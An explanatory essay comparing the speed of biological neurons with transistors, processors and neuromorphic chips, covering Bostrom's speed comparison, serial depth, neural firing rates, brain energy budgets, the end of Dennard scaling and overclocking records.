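# Biological and artificial neurons: the speed gap, the clock rates within reach and what they cost

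## What it means for a neuron or a circuit to be fast

Neurons, the cells brains compute with, signal to one another in electrical pulses about a millisecond long. Transistors, the microscopic switches computers compute with, change state in a fraction of a nanosecond, more than a million times faster. Many writers on artificial intelligence have inferred from this gap that an artificial mind could think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Whether they are right depends partly on what "fast" means, because neurons, chips and minds each have several speeds.

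The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a well-known version of the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He puts a neuron's peak speed at about 200 hertz (events per second) and a modern microprocessor's at about 2 gigahertz (two billion per second), which makes the processor ten million times faster. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, reprints the passage on its page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

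The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, which sets out to refute the comparison, uses a rate of 1 to 100 firings a second for synapses and about 1 gigahertz for a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Those figures would make the chip ten million to a billion times faster. A commenter on the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips, puts the brain at 1 to 2 kilohertz and gets a factor of one to two million. The largest of these ratios is about a thousand times the smallest, mainly because each writer compared a chip's clock cycle with a different event in the brain.

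Bostrom's two figures measure different things. The 200 hertz is the rate at which a neuron can deliver finished results, each of which may combine a thousand or more inputs. The 2 gigahertz is the rate of the timing pulses that keep a chip's parts in step, and a chip completes very little per pulse. Some estimates allow for this difference. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, for instance, supposes a thousand transistor operations for each neural one, which would still leave the machine about ten thousand times faster.

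### How a neuron produces a spike

The inside of a resting neuron is at a slightly negative voltage relative to the fluid around it. Signals from other neurons arrive at synapses, the junctions between cells, and each one raises or lowers the voltage a little. These changes fade within milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, so inputs add up only if they arrive close together. If their sum crosses a threshold, channels in the cell membrane open and sodium ions rush in, raising the voltage. Potassium ions then flow out and bring it back down. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, lasts about a millisecond. It travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to synapses on other cells, where it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the next neuron's voltage.

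The simplest mathematical model of the process is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

C dV/dt = I(t) − V/R

Here V is the voltage above rest, I the incoming current, C the membrane's capacity to store charge and R its resistance to leakage. When V reaches the threshold, the model emits a spike and resets V to zero. The time constant, RC, is the time the voltage left by an input takes to fall to about a third of its initial value. Engineers build artificial neurons that obey the same equation, and much of the difference in speed between neurons comes from the values of C, R and I.

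Neuroscientists measure several speeds in a neuron. The firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. The membrane needs a short recovery period after each spike, which limits the firing rate. Conduction velocity is the speed at which the spike travels along the fibre. Bostrom gives 120 metres per second as the upper limit. At that speed, a spike would take a little over a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain.

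Neither quantity measures how long a neuron takes to respond. A cell that spikes twice a second on average may still respond to a strong input within a few milliseconds, so dividing one second by the firing rate does not give the duration of a step in the brain's computation. Bostrom separately estimates that a mental task finished within a second leaves the brain time for about a hundred operations in a row at most, and perhaps only a few dozen. That implies roughly ten milliseconds or more per step, compared with five milliseconds between spikes at 200 hertz.

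### Gates and clocks

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls the current between two others. Its switching delay is the time it takes to change state, and much of that time goes into charging the wire that leads to the next transistor. A few transistors form a logic gate, such as an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Designers combine gates into circuits that add and multiply.

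That assembly makes a transistor a poor counterpart to a neuron. Mead estimated in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that a typical digital chip of the time switched about 10,000 transistors to carry out one operation. Many of those switch at the same time, so the number matters more for energy and chip area than for delay. The delay depends on the longest chain of gates in which each must wait for the one before it.

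Most digital chips coordinate their gates with a clock, a circuit that sends out regular timing pulses. At each pulse, storage elements capture the results of one stage and pass them to the next, so that no stage works on unfinished results. The clock rate is the number of pulses per second, and the slowest chain of gates between storage elements limits it. If that chain has n gates and each takes time t, the clock rate can be at most 1/(nt). For example, if each gate takes 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the chain has 20 gates, the chain takes 200 picoseconds, 20 times as long as a single gate, and the clock rate cannot exceed 5 gigahertz.

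A useful piece of work takes many clock pulses. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that on a graphics processor, even fetching a number from memory on the same chip takes dozens of pulses, and multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes thousands.

Some digital chips have no common clock. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes spiking circuits made from ordinary logic gates, in which the transistors' response times determine the speed. Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 fully asynchronous neuron cores, according to *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025). Engineers can't directly state the speed of such designs in gigahertz, so they have to report delays or event rates.

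### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Latency is the time from an input to the output that depends on it. Throughput is the amount of work finished per second, however many tasks run side by side. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates how much the two can differ with the example of a person who needs ten minutes to find a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in one minute. Ten ordinary people searching for the same fact would find it only a little sooner than one of them would. If each of the ten looked for a different fact, together they would match the fast worker's throughput of ten facts in ten minutes, but each fact would still take ten minutes to find.

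How much parallel workers help depends on the task's serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. Suppose a task has W operations in all and a serial depth of D. With P processing elements that each take time t per operation, the task lasts at least

T ≥ t × max(D, W/P)

The brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, so W/P is small for most tasks and D sets the limit. At ten milliseconds a step, a chain of a thousand steps takes ten seconds, and adding neurons would not shorten it. A processor with a tiny t but few processing elements may be limited by W/P instead. Bostrom's case is strongest where D sets the limit. The brain depends on massive parallelism, but many important algorithms do not divide into parallel parts, and a machine with short steps could run them in sequence at a rate neurons cannot approach.

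The distinction also matters for language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. A server can raise its throughput by answering many users at once, but this doesn't get any of them an answer sooner.

### Circuits modelled on neurons

Neuromorphic hardware consists of circuits whose structure or signalling follows that of neurons and synapses. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces the field to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, who noticed in the 1980s that even simple animals outdid digital computers at perception and movement, although the computers had faster parts. In a 1990 paper, Mead recalled "Faster than Thought", a film that engineers made about Whirlwind, an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mead reckoned that Whirlwind did less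 computation than a 1990 wristwatch, and that computers in 1990 still could not do what an insect's brain does. Mead called the slowness of nervous tissue a myth, judging the tissue by what it got done and how much energy it used. Mead put the brain's advantage over the digital technology of the day at a factor of a billion.

Mead's remedy was to stop forcing transistors into ones and zeros. A small current still flows below the voltage at which a transistor counts as switched on, and it grows exponentially with the control voltage. The current through a nerve membrane depends on voltage in much the same way. Adding signals takes almost no extra circuitry, because currents that meet on a wire add together and a capacitor sums them over time, as the membrane does in the equation above. A few transistors can then do the work of a synapse without a multiplication circuit. Mead called systems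 built this way "neuromorphic".

An analogue neuron of this type has no clock, and its designer can choose its speed. Leakage aside, the time it needs to reach threshold is C × V_th / I, where V_th is the threshold voltage. With a capacitor of one picofarad, a threshold of half a volt and an input of 50 picoamperes, this is ten milliseconds, about the pace of a biological neuron. With an input of 50 nanoamperes, the same circuit takes ten microseconds, so it is a thousand times faster. Real-time operation takes some effort in silicon. *Switched-capacitor realization of presynaptic short-term-plasticity and stop-learning synapses in 28 nm CMOS* lists currents small enough for biological real time among the attractions of Mead's approach.

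Engineers express the result as a speed-up factor, the biological time that a model covers divided by the physical time it takes:

speed-up factor = T_biological / T_physical

A chip that simulates ten seconds of neural activity in one second has a speed-up factor of 10. One that takes a hundred seconds for the same activity has a factor of 0.1, and a factor of 1 is real time. The measure applies only to models of biological systems. A language model does not simulate brain activity, so its speed has to be measured another way.

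Some circuits are meant to run in real time rather than at a high factor. Mead, working with artificial retinas that responded to moving images, wanted the time scale of a computation to match that of the events outside. *A scalable neural network emulator with MRAM-based mixed-signal circuits* gives another reason for real time, which is that researchers can now grow living neurons on the surface of a chip, and hardware that exchanges signals with them has to run at their pace.

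Digital neuromorphic chips store each neuron's voltage as a number and update it by arithmetic. One arithmetic circuit may serve many neurons in turn, so a chip with a fast clock may still run its neurons no faster than biological ones. To pass on a spike, many neuromorphic chips, both digital and analogue, send only the address of the neuron that fired. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme as well suited to communication without a shared clock.

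Digital designs are simple and suit the most advanced manufacturing processes, but *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they inherit binary logic's high energy use for switching and communication. Analogue circuits resemble real cells more closely, but according to *μBrain* they vary from one copy to the next, are expensive to design and fit fewer neurons on a chip, partly because the capacitors take up so much room. Mixed designs use analogue circuits for computation inside the neuron and usually carry the spikes digitally.

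Researchers disagree about how much of this hardware should be called neuromorphic. *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* (Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou, 2026) separates emulation, in which digital logic reproduces the behaviour of neurons, from realization, in which the physics of the device does the computing. It classes most current platforms, including the largest, as emulators. The distinction matters for speed because two chips called neuromorphic can be fast for different reasons, with the speed of one depending on a clock and a queue of updates and that of the other on a capacitor and a current.

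### Four levels at which to measure speed

Claims about fast machines refer to one of four levels, and a speed figure for one level cannot be applied to the next without further argument.

| Level | In the brain | In a machine | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | An ion channel opens or a synapse passes a signal | A transistor changes state | Switching delay |
| Circuit | A neuron integrates its inputs and spikes | An artificial neuron spikes, or a processor core executes an instruction | Firing rate, clock rate |
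| Whole network | Many connected neurons respond to a stimulus | A chip or computer runs a network of many units | Latency, throughput, speed-up factor |
| Thinking | A person solves a problem | A machine solves the same problem equally well | Physical time to the answer |

A circuit is slower than its components because signals must pass through chains of gates and wires take time to charge. Communication between circuits makes the whole network slower still. By Mead's round figure, each synapse in the brain receives about ten pulses a second. A machine that ran the same network a million times faster would have to deliver ten million pulses a second to each synapse, and speeding up the neurons would not shorten the distances those pulses travel.

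The step from network to thinking depends on how many operations the thought requires. With t now standing for the full time of one step, communication included, the ratio that matters is

speed-up in thinking = (D_human × t_human) / (D_machine × t_machine)

A machine would think faster than a brain by Bostrom's full factor of ten million only if it needed no more sequential steps than the brain and each step were ten million times shorter. If its steps were that much shorter but it needed a thousand times as many, it would be ten thousand times faster. A machine with a more direct method, which took fewer steps than the brain, could have a larger speed advantage than its components do. Bostrom's hundred operations put a bound on D_human for a split-second reaction, but nobody has counted the sequential steps in an afternoon's work on a proof.

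A fast mind does the same thinking as a human in less physical time. Bostrom calls the extreme case a speed superintelligence and distinguishes it from a large group of minds working in parallel and from a mind that thinks better thoughts. Chess shows why the comparison has to be between thinking of the same quality. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time per game. Their processors already ran at millions of cycles per second, but the programs were slower than a grandmaster at equal quality of play.

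## Recordings from neurons: how fast they signal and what speed costs them

Comparing a brain's speed with a machine's requires knowing how long a step takes in the brain, and neuroscientists have measured most of what contributes to that time. They press a fine glass pipette against a cell to record its voltage, or place an electrode close enough to detect its spikes. Recorded firing rates range from less than one spike a second to more than a thousand.

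### Firing rates from the cortex to the cerebellum

Neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and thought, mostly fire slowly. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports rates between 0.15 and 16 spikes a second for rodent neurons, with means of 1.5 to 4. Even these figures may be too high, because active cells are easier to detect with an electrode than silent ones. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) suspects that most studies of the visual cortex overrepresent active cells for this reason.

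Neurons can signal far faster in short bursts than they do on average. *The cerebellar mossy fiber synapse as a model for high-frequency transmission* (Delvendahl and Hallermann, 2016) lists the highest rates reported, most of them from rodents.

| Cell or nerve ending | Highest rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|
| Pyramidal neurons, the main cells of the cortex | 300, within bursts |
| "Chattering" cells of the cortex | about 800, within bursts |
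| Fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit nearby cortical cells | 500, sustained |
| Touch detectors of spiders | 600 |
| Calyx of Held, a large nerve ending in the hearing pathway | about 1,000 |
| Mossy fibre endings in the cerebellum | 1,000 in living animals, 1,600 in brain slices |

The fastest of these cells reach five to eight times Bostrom's peak of 200 hertz, but all of them average much less than their maximum. The mossy fibre endings, for example, reach 1,000 hertz only between some pairs of spikes and average about 350 hertz over a short burst.

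### The fastest known synapse

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to time movements. Mossy fibres bring it information from the senses and other parts of the brain, and each of their endings contacts between ten and a hundred small neurons called granule cells. Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrafast action potentials mediate kilohertz signaling at a central synapse*, measured how fast this connection can signal. They recorded simultaneously from an ending and a connected granule cell in slices of cerebellum from mature mice, kept at body temperature.

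The spikes in the endings lasted an average of 107 microseconds (millionths of a second) at half their height, measured across 44 endings. The granule cell responded an average of 457 microseconds after the spike, measured across 14 pairs. The team then stimulated the fibres at 250 to 2,000 hertz to find the fastest train of eleven spikes that an ending could produce without missing one. The limit averaged 1,000 hertz across ten endings and reached 1,600 hertz in one.

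To test whether signals at that rate reach the next cell, the experimenters also drove endings with twenty pulses at 1,000 hertz and found that the granule cell kept responding. In one pair, the size of the later responses implied that the ending released about one vesicle, or packet of transmitter, every millisecond. An ending probably could not keep this up for long. When the team held endings at a raised voltage for up to a tenth of a second, each connection replaced about 350 vesicles a second on average, roughly a third of what it would use at 1,000 hertz if each spike released one vesicle.

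Such rates occur in live animals as well as in slices driven by an experimenter. In *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013) recorded from granule cells in rabbits and mice without anaesthesia and found bursts of tens of spikes at over 800 hertz after sensory stimuli.

The spike is brief because potassium channels open very quickly and end it. When the experimenters blocked the two main types of these channels with a drug, the spikes lengthened to about a millisecond. According to *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, fast synapses in general need brief spikes, quick transmitter release and quick receptors.

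Most synapses lack some of this equipment. *Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses* reports measurements from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mossy fibres there share a name with those of the cerebellum but work more slowly. The receiving cell's voltage began to rise 1.06 milliseconds after the spike and took another 3.6 milliseconds to go from 20% to 80% of its peak. A single input made the cell fire only about one time in eight. A neuron that needs several such inputs to fire will take longer, because it has to wait for them to add up.

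The timing of a spike can vary by much less than any of these durations. Delvendahl (2017), in *Mechanismen der synaptischen Übertragung an der zerebellären Moosfaser-Körnerzell-Synapse*, cites nerve fibres from whiskers and from the inner ear that fire at the same time after each repeat of a stimulus, to within about 20 microseconds. This precision helps an animal locate a sound, but it doesn't shorten the delay before the spike arrives.

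### How thickness and myelin set conduction velocity

A spike moves along an axon because the current that enters at one point spreads through the core of the fibre and raises the voltage of the next stretch to threshold. The core resists this current, and the membrane has to charge up before its channels open. A thicker fibre has a core with less resistance, so the current reaches further in the same time. In a bare axon of diameter d, the distance it reaches grows with the square root of d, while the membrane's time constant stays the same. The velocity v therefore follows

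v ∝ √d

Many axons have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulation that other cells wrap around them in segments. Myelin reduces current leakage and the charge the membrane takes up, so the fibre has to renew the spike only at the short gaps between segments. Thicker fibres have longer segments, and in myelinated axons the spike's speed is proportional to the fibre's diameter, as *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function* explains. Axons in the brain and spinal cord that are thinner than about half a micrometre (0.0005 millimetres) generally have no myelin.

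By a textbook rule of thumb, a myelinated fibre conducts at about six metres per second for each micrometre of its outer diameter. Bostrom's upper limit of 120 metres per second would thus need a fibre about 20 micrometres thick, and few fibres in the brain are nearly that thick. Perge, Koch and colleagues (2009), in *How the Optic Nerve Allocates Space, Energy Capacity, and Information*, found that most axons in the optic nerve are thin, with diameters most often near 0.7 micrometres. The rule implies a speed of about five metres per second for such a fibre, so a spike needs about 30 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Many signals between distant parts of the brain must therefore spend more time in transit than at the synapse.

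Faster fibres take up more space. To double its conduction velocity, a myelinated axon must double in diameter, which quadruples its cross-section. An unmyelinated axon would need four times the diameter and sixteen times the cross-section. If every fibre grew thicker, cells would also be further apart and spikes would have further to travel. In *Power-law for axon diameters at branch point*, Chklovskii and Stepanyants (2003) hypothesise that axons evolved to keep delays short while taking up as little volume as possible, and derive from this how thick an axon's branches should be where it divides.

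### The brain's energy budget

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. This is the power released by burning 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, the median estimate Lennie cites for young adults. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The restless brain*, and a demanding task often raises the brain's consumption by less than 5%.

How much more energy a faster brain would need depends on what its neurons use energy for. Sodium enters a neuron during a spike, and more sodium enters the receiving cells at its synapses. Molecular pumps then push the ions back out, using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used anatomical and physiological data to estimate how much energy each process uses in the rodent brain. They attributed 47% of signalling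 energy to spikes, 34% to the effects on receiving cells and 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage.

Those shares assume an average of four spikes a second. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, a database entry that reproduces the calculation, gives about 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP molecules for each spike and its effects. Resting costs add about 4.4 × 10⁸ a second whether or not the cell fires. With r as the firing rate, the budget for one neuron is

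ATP per second ≈ 4.4 × 10⁸ + r × 7.1 × 10⁸

Doubling a neuron's firing rate from four to eight spikes a second would multiply the energy it uses for signalling by almost 1.9, so at ordinary rates this energy is nearly proportional to how often the neuron fires.

Later work lowered the estimate of the energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated it from the giant axon of the squid, and *Synapses* explains that vertebrate axons waste less sodium. A revised budget, which *Energetic Constraints* quotes, puts the spike at 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, about a third of the original figure. The spike's share of the total energy is then around 20%, and the share used by the effects on receiving cells rises to about 50%. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives nearly the same division, with another 20% for the resting voltage. These figures may be revised again, since *Cerebral blood flow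 and energy demand* suggests that the budgets underestimate the energy used to recycle vesicles. Because synapses now account for most of the energy, a more efficient spike would save only a modest part of it.

The budgets also leave out a large share of the brain's energy use. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, put the share directly related to information processing at only about half. In brain slices from young rats, they traced much of the rest to maintaining the cells' internal skeletons and making fats.

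### How much firing the cortex can sustain

Lennie turned the budget around and asked how often the neurons of the human cortex could fire on the energy they receive. Human neurons are larger than a rat's and have more synapses, and Lennie estimated that a spike costs 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules in all, 3.3 times as much as in the rat. That comes to about 0.2 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). The cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Upkeep of the cells takes half of them and the resting voltages most of the other half, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for moving the ions that spikes displace. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules of pumping per spike, the sustainable average is

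3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

On average, each neuron fires one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, that average allows only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, even with all the others silent. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses.

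Lennie's average firing rate is an estimate built on other estimates, and nobody has recorded from enough human neurons to confirm it. When Lennie chose assumptions that all lowered the energy needed per spike, the result was 0.94 spikes a second. Lennie also used the older estimate of the energy needed to send a spike along the axon. Cutting that to a third, in line with the later revision, would raise the average only to a little over 0.2 spikes a second, because synapses account for more than half of the total energy. It therefore looks fairly safe to conclude that human cortical neurons must be silent most of the time, though their exact firing rate remains uncertain.

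The recovery time of the membrane limits how fast a single neuron can fire, and fast-spiking cells in the cortex can reach 500 hertz. But the energy supply limits the average rate of all the cells together. Lennie's result implies that a cortex averaging even 100 hertz would use about 79 times its normal energy.

### Why faster cells cost more

The budgets cover the energy needed to use a neuron more often. A neuron built to respond faster may also use more energy for each signal, and some of the best evidence comes from the eyes of flies. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) compared the same type of light-sensing cell in four species. These cells send smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes. The experimenters repeatedly showed each cell a randomly flickering light, separated the repeatable part of its response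 from the noise, and calculated how many bits of information the cell carried per second. They estimated its energy use from its voltage and electrical resistance.

In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits a second and those of the flesh fly *Sarcophaga* about 1,000. The flesh fly's cells used 25 times as much energy to carry five times as much information. Even when both carried information at the same modest rate, the flesh fly's cell used about ten times as much energy as the fruit fly's. Across the four species, energy use grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the highest information rate, though Niven and colleagues call the exponent preliminary because it is based on only four points.

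The equation for a leaky neuron explains much of the energy penalty. A cell follows quick changes only if its time constant RC is short. It can shorten the time constant by opening more potassium channels, which lowers R, but then more ions leak across the membrane even when the cell isn't signaling, and the pumps use energy to return them. Some of the extra energy in the larger flies goes into accuracy, since their cells also have more light-catching parts and so less noise. This means the 25-fold figure overstates the energy needed for speed alone.

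Spiking neurons also show diminishing returns. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares a motion-sensing neuron in two kinds of fly and finds that the blowfly's neuron fires about 45% faster than the flesh fly's but carries only 20% more information.

Carter and Bean (2009, *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*) measured how much sodium enters mouse neurons during a spike at body temperature. Cortical pyramidal neurons let in only about 25% more than the minimum needed to raise their voltage. Fast-spiking neurons were less efficient because their spikes are so short that the voltage falls before all the sodium channels have shut. Sodium then keeps entering while potassium leaves, and the two currents partly cancel.

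Axons need more volume to carry information at a higher rate. In *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012) surveyed 16 groups of nerve fibres with diameters from about 0.1 to 10 micrometres. Diameter appeared to rise in proportion to firing rate, so an axon that fires twice as often has about four times the volume. An axon also has to more than double its firing rate to double the information it carries. Perge and colleagues conclude that doubling the information would more than quadruple the axon's volume and energy use, and that axons should carry information at the lowest rate that will do.

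Other results complicate the rule that faster signalling takes more energy. In the ultrafast mossy fibre endings, total sodium entry was 1.76 times the amount that had entered by the spike's peak. Ritzau Jost and colleagues considered this efficient for such a short spike, and Delvendahl and Hallermann take it as evidence that no physical law forces fast firing to waste much energy. *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials* (Yu, 2012) found in models and experiments that warming a neuron shortens its spikes and also reduces the wasted sodium.

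Delvendahl and Hallermann also argue that fast neurons can save energy for the brain as a whole. One neuron firing at 20 hertz produces as many spikes as four firing at 5 hertz, and the brain has one cell to maintain instead of four. Perge and colleagues, however, would expect several thin, slow axons to use less energy than one thick, fast one, wherever the receiving cells can combine their signals. Which arrangement uses less energy depends on how much of a neuron's energy goes into upkeep and how steeply its energy use rises with firing rate, and both vary between cells.

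### Is the brain's pace the best possible?

The recordings compare one neuron with another on energy, volume and information. None of them measured how intelligence would change if the whole brain ran faster or slower, so they don't show that evolution has found the best speed for thinking.

The recordings suggest that animals have fast neurons where speed is useful. The flesh fly needs quicker eyes than the fruit fly because it flies faster. Mammals have neurons that can fire at a thousand hertz in the pathways for hearing and movement, while neurons in the cortex average a few spikes a second at most. Living cells can therefore signal faster than the cortex does, and its slowness is probably a compromise due to a fixed food supply and a skull of limited size. A machine with its own power supply would face a different compromise. How much power a sped-up brain would need is a separate question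 for physics.

### How many steps fit into a fast reaction

The delays limit how many neural steps can follow one another in a short time. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated this limit in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything useful, and people carry out complex acts, such as recognising something and responding to it, in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for fewer than a hundred steps in sequence. Programs of the time needed far more steps for similar tasks, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel at each step.

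Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot tightened the limit on how long visual recognition takes in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They showed volunteers unfamiliar photographs for only 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond if the picture contained an animal. Scalp electrodes picked up different signals for pictures with and without animals from about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The volunteers took longer than that to respond, since they still had to decide and move a finger. Part of the early difference might reflect simple visual features that animal pictures tend to share, in which case full recognition would take somewhat longer.

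The number of steps depends heavily on how long one takes:

| Time per step | Basis | Steps in 150 ms | Steps in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | Delay at the cerebellar mossy fibre synapse | 300 | 1,000 |
| 5 ms | Delay and voltage rise at the hippocampal synapse | 30 | 100 |
| 10 ms | The step implied by Bostrom's hundred operations in a second | 15 | 50 |

The top row is unrealistic for vision because it counts only the delay at the fastest known synapse. It leaves out the time the next cell needs to reach threshold and the time spikes take to travel. The other rows are more plausible, but their step counts are still too high because the retina uses part of the 150 milliseconds before any signal reaches the cortex. For recognising an animal, 10 to 30 steps seems reasonable, and Feldman and Ballard's figure of a hundred steps is about right for a complete reaction.

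When each step takes 10 milliseconds, a neuron has little time to signal by its firing rate. A cell firing at 50 hertz spikes every 20 milliseconds, so it will usually have fired once or not at all before the next stage has to respond. The information must lie largely in which cells fire and how soon.

The count treats each neuron's response as one step, although a neuron's branches may carry out several operations in sequence before it fires. It also applies only to quick reactions. Four hours of thought allows about 1.4 million steps at 10 milliseconds each, or 2.9 million at 5. These figures are upper limits on the serial depth of the work, which may be much lower if much of the time goes on repetition and false starts.

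## Measurements of transistors and processors: why clocks stay at a few gigahertz

Laboratory transistors can amplify signals at hundreds of gigahertz, but the processors on sale in 2026 run at a few gigahertz. Processor clock rates rose quickly until the mid-2000s and have grown by only about half since then, mainly because of heat.

### Switching delay and power

A transistor switches the next gate by charging or discharging the wire that leads to it and the transistor terminals at the far end. If this load has a capacitance C, raising it to the supply voltage V takes a charge of CV. With a current I, the switching delay is about

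t ≈ CV / I

For a load of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), a supply of 1 volt and a current of 100 microamperes, the delay is 10 picoseconds. An analogue neuron also reaches its threshold by charging a capacitor, but the capacitor is larger and the current is much smaller.

Each time the load charges, the power supply provides an energy of CV². Half of this turns into heat in the transistor straight away, and the other half does so when the load discharges. If C now stands for the capacitance of the whole chip, and a fraction a of it charges in an average clock cycle, a chip with clock rate f has a dynamic power of

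P = aCV²f

A chip with a total capacitance of 200 nanofarads, a tenth of which charges in each cycle, would use 100 watts at 1 volt and 5 gigahertz.

Doubling the clock rate more than doubles the power, because a transistor has to deliver more current to switch faster, which requires a higher voltage. In the simplest model, the current grows with the square of the amount by which V exceeds the threshold at which the transistor turns on. When V is far above the threshold, the current is roughly proportional to V², the delay to 1/V, and the highest possible clock rate to V. By the formula, power then rises with the cube of the clock rate, so doubling the clock multiplies the power by 2 × 2² = 8. The chip does twice as much work per second, so each operation takes four times the energy.

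Small modern transistors do worse than this at high voltages, because their current grows with the supply voltage minus the threshold, raised to an exponent closer to 1.3 than to 2. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, raising the supply from 1 to 2 volts would speed up the clock by only about 60%, but the chip would use more than six times the power.

Slower clocks save energy for the same reason. Under the cube rule, two processor cores at half the clock rate and half the voltage each use an eighth of the power, so together they match the throughput of one full-speed core at a quarter of the power. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that this works only if dividing up the task adds little work. Serial work would take twice as long because it can't be split between the cores.

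### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, engineers could raise clock rates without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and several colleagues had published the method in 1974, and it became known as Dennard scaling. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) sets out the steps. Each new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its former size, which halves its area. Cutting the voltage to 0.7 times keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. The capacitance and the delay also fall to 0.7 times, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power of each transistor becomes

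0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

times what it was. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each uses half the power, so the power density, the heat produced per unit of area, stays constant.

The scheme depended on lowering the supply voltage in every generation, and eventually engineers could not lower it far enough. A transistor is slow when its supply voltage is close to its threshold, so the threshold has to be lowered too. But a small current flows even when a transistor is off, the same current that Mead's circuits compute with, and it grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. In a digital chip with billions of transistors, this current wastes power.

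Voltages had fallen too slowly for years. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) puts the reduction at about 15% per generation instead of 30%. If the clock still speeds up by 40%, heat per unit of area rises by about 40% with each generation, by the same arithmetic. Microprocessors had passed the power density of a hot plate's heating coil by the early 1990s, and theirs kept rising for about ten more years.

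*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock rates that followed at about 4 gigahertz. Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of heat. Manufacturers then used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. According to *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), arithmetic no longer got faster, but chips could do more of it at once. Chips also could not run all their transistors at full voltage at the same time, so designers began to leave parts of each chip switched off at any moment.

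### Clock rates in 2026 and the overclocking records

The fastest desktop processors now run at around 6 gigahertz. Intel's Core i9-13900KS was the first to reach 6.0 gigahertz as sold, according to the overclocker SkatterBencher (2024). AI chips have slower clocks, with Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, both peaking at around 2 gigahertz. These chips have thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, so adding units is a more efficient way to increase throughput than raising the voltage and the clock.

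Overclockers, hobbyists and professionals who run chips beyond their rated speed, show how much faster silicon can run when cooling costs don't matter. *9206 MHz* (Hofer, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an overclocker known as wytiwx set the latest record for a commercially available processor, running one core of an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9.206 gigahertz with liquid helium cooling. The chip was specially selected, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. If its voltage had to rise in proportion to its clock rate, the core would have used about 3.6 times the power it needs at 6 gigahertz, not counting the energy needed to liquefy the helium.

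These records have barely risen. AMD chips held the record at about 8.8 gigahertz for a decade, and it has risen by less than 5% since then. The record for graphics processors is lower. *AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record* (Khullar, 2026) describes a run at 4.837 gigahertz under liquid nitrogen, which beat the previous best by 48 megahertz, or 1%.

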